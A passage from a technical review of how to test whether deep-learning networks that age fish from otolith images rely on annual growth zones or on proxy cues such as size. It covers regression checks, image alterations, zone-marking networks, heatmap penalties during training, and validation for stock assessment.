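If the true counts have a standard deviation of 2 zones and the reader's errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, b₁ is 4/(4 + 2.25), or 0.64, and the regression attributes part of the count's effect to size. Averaging the counts of four independent readers would raise b₁ to about 0.88, but averaging would not help if all four missed the same crowded zones. A network that underestimates the age of old fish will also have a b₁ below 1, whatever cue it uses.

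A high b₁ doesn't prove that the network counts zones either. Among otoliths of equal size, those from older fish may also be thicker and darker, or have longer fingers, and the network could rely on these features instead of the zones.

A researcher could try a rough version of this test on the public dataset from Martinsen and colleagues, using their cross-validated predictions. Body length would have to replace otolith size, which the scaled images no longer show directly, and males and females would need separate analyses. The result would show whether predictions follow read age among fish of equal length, but not whether the zones were the reason they did, because each otolith has only one reading and many zones are lost in the small images.

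### Changing only the zones or only the size

Altering the images can separate cues that occur together in real fish. The table shows how the predicted age should change if a network relies on only one cue.

| Change to the image | Counts zones | Uses otolith size | Uses relative size of nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the zones, keep outline and nucleus | Changes | Same | Same |
| Enlarge the whole otolith | Same | Rises | Same |
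| Stretch only the part outside the nucleus | Same | Rises | Rises |

Blurring only the zones would test whether a high b₁ comes from them. If the predictions stay the same, the network must have used something else, such as thickness. If the predictions change, the researcher still needs the control blur along the bands.

Resizing the otolith while leaving the background unchanged would test b₂ directly. In the example where size adds 2 years per millimetre, enlarging an 8 mm otolith by 10% should raise the predicted age by 1.6 years. The altered sizes should stay within the range of the training images. The researcher should resize the otolith in the original photograph, before shrinking the photograph for the network, because reducing an already small image could erase more zones.

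Enlarging the otolith also enlarges its nucleus, so a network that compares their sizes would pass the test even though it estimates age from growth. That network would fail a test that stretches only the part outside the nucleus, which widens each zone without changing the number of zones.

### Testing on other fish

Comparing fast-growing and slow-growing fish tests the network without editing any images. Among fish of the same age, a network that relies on size will predict higher ages for larger fish. The researcher can plot predicted age minus actual age against otolith size within each age group. A clear upward slope would count against reliance on zones, even if the average error is small.

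A less direct test is to give the network extra information about the fish. If growth differs between areas, a network that relies on size should become more accurate when it is also given the place of capture, because it can then apply a different growth rate in each area. Hutniczak added coordinates and date of capture to the Pacific halibut networks and found only a small improvement, and adding sex made little further difference. This is only weak evidence against heavy reliance on size, because the images might already have contained the same information, or growth might have differed too little to matter. In an earlier report, Hutniczak noted that the pattern of growth rings also varies considerably between areas, so even a network that uses the rings could benefit from knowing the location.

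A network can perform poorly on another laboratory's photographs for reasons unrelated to growth. One trained on Norwegian photographs of Greenland halibut otoliths had an RMSE of 5.12 years on Icelandic photographs and consistently overestimated age. After researchers adapted it with Icelandic photographs but no Icelandic ages, the RMSE fell to 1.94 years. Much of the original error therefore probably came from differences in the photographs' lighting, background and magnification. Photographing the same otoliths in both laboratories would isolate this effect.

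The age labels can also differ. ICES's *Roadmap for AI Integration in SmartDots platform* notes that strong disagreement between readers can mean that laboratories use different criteria. ICES workshops produce reference collections of images with known or agreed ages. Agreed ages make the labels more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

### Why known ages matter

Readers' errors can make a size-based network look better than it is. Suppose two fish are both 15 years old, but one grew faster. Readers correctly age the fast grower at 15, but miss three crowded zones in the slow grower and age it at 12. A network that relies on size might also predict 15 and 12, and match the readers perfectly. A network that found every zone would predict 15 for both, but its correct answer for the slow grower would count as an error unless the predictions were compared with the true ages.

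Readers can be inaccurate even when the method is sound. For Pacific halibut, Hutniczak cites a radiocarbon study in which ring counts gave unbiased ages, but also an earlier study using the fluorescent marker OTC that found biases among readers.

Fish reared from hatching would provide true ages, though their growth may differ from that of wild fish. OTC-marked wild fish provide only the time since tagging, but a researcher could remove everything outside the fluorescent line from the photograph and compare the predicted age before and after. For a fish recaptured four years after tagging, the difference should be about four years, whether the fish grew quickly or slowly. If the difference depends on the width of the removed strip instead, the network is probably using growth. The trimmed image would not exactly match the otolith at tagging, because the remaining part has also thickened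 since then.

### An order of work

A researcher with a trained network could start with the checks that take the least effort. The researcher should use test fish that were not used in training and write down the expected results in advance. If several networks from different training runs are available, the researcher should test each one separately.

1. **Check the input.** Ask readers to count zones in the images at the size the network receives, and measure the width of the narrowest bands. If the outer zones have disappeared, the network cannot be counting them. It could still use the inner zones.

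2. **Make heatmaps.** Include fish with large prediction errors, and check that the maps depend on the network's weights and on the age they explain. Relevance on the zones that is no higher than in the control areas would count against reliance on zones, but only weakly, because the map may be wrong.

3. **Compare zones with size.** Fit the regression to existing predictions, using counts from several readers. A b₁ near 0 with a clearly positive b₂ would be strong evidence against reliance on zones.

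4. **Alter the images.** Blur the zones, enlarge the otolith and stretch the part outside the nucleus. If removing visible zones has no more effect than the control blur, the network probably does not rely on them. A predicted age that rises when the otolith is enlarged or stretched would show that the network uses size or growth, though it might use zones as well.

5. **Retrain if the question is whether zones are necessary.** Train new networks on images without zones. If they are just as accurate, age can be predicted without zones from this collection. That would not show that the original network ignored them.

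6. **Test other populations.** Use fast and slow growers, and photograph some otoliths in two laboratories. Ages that are too high for fast growers and too low for slow growers would count against reliance on zones. A change in predicted age between two photographs of the same otolith would point to an imaging artefact.

7. **Use fish of known age.** Repeat the comparison of fast and slow growers with true ages. If the errors still follow growth, readers' mistakes in the test ages cannot be the explanation. The network may have learned the pattern from biased training labels, however, so the researcher should also have readers age the same fish and compare their errors with the network's.

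## Can a network be made to use the annual zones?

Researchers can train a network to mark the annual zones instead of training it on ages and explaining its predictions afterwards. A simple program then counts the marks, and an age reader can see in the image which bands the program counted. Researchers can also keep training on ages but add a penalty when the network's heatmap assigns relevance to the wrong parts of the image.

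### Outlining the zones

Cayetano (2024), in *Fish Age Reading and Otolith Analysis Using Deep Learning*, tested two network designs, Mask R-CNN and U-Net, on photographs of thin otolith sections. Mask R-CNN outlines each zone as a separate object and gives it a confidence score. U-Net classifies each pixel as part of a zone or not. U-Net's training puts extra weight on the pixels between neighbouring zones, because the outlines of crowded zones near the edge otherwise tend to merge.

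For the training images, Cayetano painted over the winter band of each zone where it crosses the two main reading axes, one on each side of the nucleus. After training, a program counts the bands outward from the nucleus along each axis and takes the higher count as the age. A zone missed on one side therefore doesn't lower the age if it is found on the other, but a single false band can add a year.

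One collection held 660 images of North Sea fish aged 1 to 11, mostly saithe and cod. The other held 1,155 images of Baltic cod aged 1 to 5, whose ages researchers had validated with tetracycline marks. Cayetano trained on only 132 North Sea and 150 Baltic images. For comparison, Cayetano retrained the network design of Moen and colleagues on the same images and tried an older method that counts brightness peaks between the nucleus and the edge.

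| Method | Exact age, North Sea | Exact age, Baltic |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ages | 55% | 87% |
| U-Net | 54% | 72% |
| Mask R-CNN | 46% | 72% |
| Counting brightness peaks | 26% | 54% |

So few images can be enough because each one contains several zones. The North Sea training set had 12 fish of each age from 1 to 11, which together have 792 zones.

On the North Sea images, the differences between the network trained on ages and the two zone-marking networks could be due to chance. On the Baltic cod, the network trained on ages was clearly better. Absolute otolith size probably doesn't explain why, because the magnification varied to fit each otolith into the picture. The network could still have used proportions or texture.

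Part of the gap may come from a counting rule. Many of the zone-marking networks' errors involved a band at the otolith's edge. Whether readers count such a band depends on its width and the date of capture. Cayetano lacked the date or the scale for some images, so the program counted every band it found. A network trained on ages could have learned some of this rule from the labels.

The zone-marking networks did better when the test images differed from the training images. When Cayetano removed the background and increased the brightness, the network trained on ages lost much of its accuracy, while the two zone-marking networks lost little. Cayetano also trained the networks on North Sea fish aged 1 to 7 and tested them on fish aged 8 to 11. The network trained on ages got almost none right, while the zone-marking networks got a reasonable share. They only had to find more bands of a familiar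 kind, whereas the network trained on ages had never been trained to give an answer above 7. Cayetano cautions that newer networks trained on ages might not have these weaknesses.

*An interactive AI-driven platform for fish age reading* (Cayetano, Stransky and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where readers correct the outlines and retrain the networks. With more training images, the best U-Net gave the exact age for 62.5% of the North Sea fish and 77.8% of the Baltic cod. Starting from a network trained on otoliths generally worked better than starting from one trained on everyday photographs. Accuracy still declined from age 9 onward.

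The group raised accuracy further with a random forest, a statistical model that learned to combine the ages estimated by several networks. This gives up some of the method's main advantage, which is that a reader can check the age against marks in the image. If every network counts eight zones but the forest has learned that they tend to miss one, it may output nine, and the reader will not find a ninth mark.

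### Placing marks from the centre outward

In *Annotating otoliths with a deep generative model*, Bojesen, Denechaud and Malde (2023) trained a network to place marks on cod otoliths as a reader does, one after another from the centre to the edge. Four expert readers rated marks from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or the network had placed them. The network's marks scored 4.22 on average, and the experts' marks scored 4.33.

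The number of marks matched the experts' count in only 64% of otoliths, or 69% when the researchers ran the network repeatedly with random variation. A network can mark most zones correctly and still get the age wrong, because a single missed zone or false mark can make the count wrong. Suppose a network finds each zone with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, and never adds a false one. It would count all the zones in 77% of five-year-old fish (0.95⁵) but in 36% of 20-year-olds (0.95²⁰).

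At the ICES workshop in October 2025, Bojesen presented a similar project on saithe, trained on about 3,000 marked images. At each step, the network estimates where the next mark should go and whether it should stop. If sₙ is the probability that it stops after n marks, the probability of each age is

P(age = n) = sₙ × (1 − s₀)(1 − s₁) … (1 − sₙ₋₁)

Suppose the network never stops before seven marks, stops after seven with a probability of 0.1, stops after eight with a probability of 0.6 if it gets that far, and otherwise stops after nine. The probabilities for ages 7, 8 and 9 are then 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36, and a reader can see that the doubt concerns the last two zones. Godiksen and colleagues call the early saithe results promising but give no accuracy figure.

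They also summarise a turbot project that Mariia Tiurina presented. A network finds two triangular sectors in the upper part of the otolith and marks the zones in each, and a program then joins broken pieces. The marks agreed well with an expert's, especially in fish under six years old, but the predicted ages had limited accuracy.

*Automatic detection of fish scale circuli using deep learning* (Hanson, Ounsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that marks circuli, the fine rings on salmon scales. Trained on 40,678 marked circuli, it reached an average precision of 95.1% and performed about as well as a second human labeller. Its confidence was lower for the closely spaced rings from the salmon's time in fresh water. A salmon forms many circuli a year, so they measure growth and do not directly give its age.

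A network could place marks that look right without finding the zones, by estimating their number from the otolith's proportions and spacing the marks at typical distances. A reader would notice this where the bands are clear, but perhaps not at the crowded edge of an old otolith. Cayetano's test on older fish is some evidence against this, because networks trained on otoliths with at most seven zones could still count eight or more. Blurring only the zones would be a stronger test, because the marks should disappear if the network relies on the zones.

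### Penalising the heatmap during training

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term to the loss function that penalises the network for responding to pixels that an expert has marked as irrelevant:

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The index n runs over the images, k over the classes and i over the pixels. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, in which y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the predicted probability. In the middle term, A is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, so the loss rises if a slight change to an irrelevant pixel would change the output. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The researcher sets λ₁ so that the first two terms are about the same size.

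Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradient at irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge it at relevant ones. A network that is confident in its answer can have a small gradient even at a pixel that matters, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

The method was tested on tiny images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the colours of the corners and the other about three pixels in the top row. Without the penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Penalising it for relying on the corners made it learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the total, or 50 if every training batch included some of them.

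In another test, they added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network's accuracy on the test images was 55%, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested without the squares. Adding the penalty solved the problem. Schramowski and colleagues used the same kind of penalty to stop their sugar beet network from relying on the agar.

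The method can also work without an expert's mask. The researcher trains one network, then trains a second with a penalty on the pixels where the first network's gradient was largest, and repeats until accuracy falls. With otoliths, this might produce one network that uses the outline, another that uses the nucleus and perhaps one that uses the zones. A biologist could then choose among them.

For a network that predicts age as a number, the penalty would apply to the gradient of the predicted age. It could discourage the network from using the background or a paper label, but it is poorly suited to discouraging the use of otolith size. Even if the biologist marked the whole outline as irrelevant, the network could still infer size from the position of the outermost zone, which the mask has to leave unpenalized so that the network can count it.

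### When only the map improves

A penalty on the heatmap can fall to zero without changing what the network relies on. Suppose a pixel near the outline has a brightness of 0.1 in small otoliths and 0.9 in large ones, and the network's predicted age rises only between brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.6. The gradient at that pixel would be zero in every training image, and so would the penalty, but the network would still use the pixel to tell small otoliths from large ones. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) raises the related problem that gradient maps can change greatly while the predictions stay the same.

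*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) found this kind of failure in networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. People had marked the words that justified each label, and the penalty pushed the attention map of the network's last layer towards those words. The researchers then scored how well different maps ranked the marked words above the others.

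| Map | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention (penalised) | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Gradient × input | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI, which traces information through all layers | 59.0 | 64.5 |

The penalised map improved greatly, but the others hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the network still used other words in its earlier layers, which the penalised map did not cover. The penalised networks also did slightly better on reviews from other sources. Better results on new data alone therefore do not show that a penalty has made a network use the intended evidence.

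The researchers could also change the other maps by forcing the network to keep the penalty very low on a map that covers all layers. With attention rollout, this lowered the F1 score by about 1 to 3 points. With gradient × input, it lowered the F1 score on one set of film reviews from 91 to 76. These networks classified text, so the drop may not be the same size for otoliths.

*Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports a similar difficulty on artificial data, where the researchers knew the correct answer. Several kinds of penalty reduced reliance on a shortcut in linear models but not in neural networks. A biologist who trains a network with a penalty should therefore check it with a different heatmap method and by altering the images.

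### What zone marking costs

A network trained on ages needs only photographs and the ages readers have assigned to them, but for a zone-marking network, someone also has to mark the zones. Godiksen and colleagues point out that many institutes break otoliths and read them under a microscope. These institutes would have to embed, section and photograph the otoliths before anyone could mark them. The extra work is smaller for many flatfish, because readers often use whole otoliths that staff already photograph.

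Some of the marks already exist, because readers who take part in ICES exchanges place dots on the zones in a program called SmartDots. Cayetano designed the outlining method so that it can learn from such dots. ILVO, a Belgian research institute, has its own version of SmartDots, where it is testing an assistant that suggests a reading for experts to check.

Zone marking also needs images sharp enough to show the zones, but the whole photograph need not be processed at full size. In the Greenland halibut photographs, a full-height strip 200 pixels wide would keep the zones along the growth axis at their original width. It would contain about 390,000 pixels, compared with 5 million in the whole photograph and 50,000 in the shrunken version.

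Readers' mistakes, including the bias for young fish reported in ICES's *Report Event 436 Greenland halibut*, enter the training data through marks just as they do through read ages. But another reader can spot a skipped band in the marked image, which is impossible from the age alone.

Cayetano left out fish less than a year old because their otoliths have no annual zones to mark. Training on many images without marks tends to teach the network to mark nothing.

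### Is a proxy cue good enough?

A stock assessment depends more on the number of fish at each age than on the correct age of every fish. Suppose a stock has 1,000 five-year-olds and 200 fish of every other age, and a network is right half the time, one year too high a quarter of the time, and one year too low a quarter of the time. It will assign age 5 to 600 fish and ages 4 and 6 to 400 fish each. The strong year class will look much weaker than it is, but scientists who know the error rates can correct for this. Hutniczak notes that the spread of age estimates around the true age is a main input to the Pacific halibut assessment. That assessment also still uses older age data that readers took from the otolith's surface, with all fish aged 20 and over in those data grouped together.

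Proxy cues can also save work. Godiksen and colleagues cite an estimate that infrared spectroscopy would cut the time needed to age 12,000 cod otoliths from 150 days to 96, with readers counting zones in only 200 of them. Traditional ageing no longer works for some stocks, such as eastern Baltic cod, because their otoliths have become too hard to read. Requiring a zone count would leave scientists without ages for these fish.

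Godiksen and colleagues, by contrast, favour methods that let an expert verify each age. A zone count also assumes that one zone forms each year, which researchers can test, for example with radiocarbon. According to *Age Validation Methods*, fish that hatched before 1958 have little radiocarbon in the otolith core, and those that hatched after 1968 have much more. If a fish caught in 1990 has 20 visible zones, it should have hatched in 1970. If its core contains little radiocarbon, the fish was probably more than 30 years old and the count missed many zones.

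Researchers can validate a network's predicted ages in the same way, even if the network does not count zones. If zones form every year in both fast-growing and slow-growing fish, a correct count still gives the right age when growth changes. If the network relies on size, however, a successful test applies only to fish that grow like those in the test. After growth speeds up, the network may estimate the age of a 10-year-old fish as 12.

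A proxy cue can fail even if growth stays the same. Suppose otoliths of a certain size are equally typical of five- and six-year-olds, but the training data contained twice as many five-year-olds. The best estimate for that size is then 5.33 years. If a strong year class later makes six-year-olds twice as common as five-year-olds, the best estimate becomes 5.67, but the network will still predict 5.33. Getting the age distribution right in the training year is therefore weak evidence that the network will get it right in later years. Hutniczak's comparison of predicted and read age distributions used fish from 2019, the same year as the training images.

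A proxy cue is easier to defend if readers keep counting zones in some of the fish every year. Hutniczak proposes that experts re-examine perhaps 10 or 20% of the images, chosen because the networks disagree about them. Networks that share a proxy cue can agree on a wrong age, so the agency would also need experts to check a random sample to measure bias.

The sample would have to be large to include enough old fish. If the differences between predicted and read ages have a standard deviation of 1.8 years, about 50 fish in an age group are enough to detect an average error of half a year (two standard errors). Only 2.6% of the Pacific halibut in the 2019 collection were 21 or older, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 26 of them. The agency could add large fish to the sample, but it would miss old fish that grew slowly, whose ages a size-based network is most likely to underestimate.
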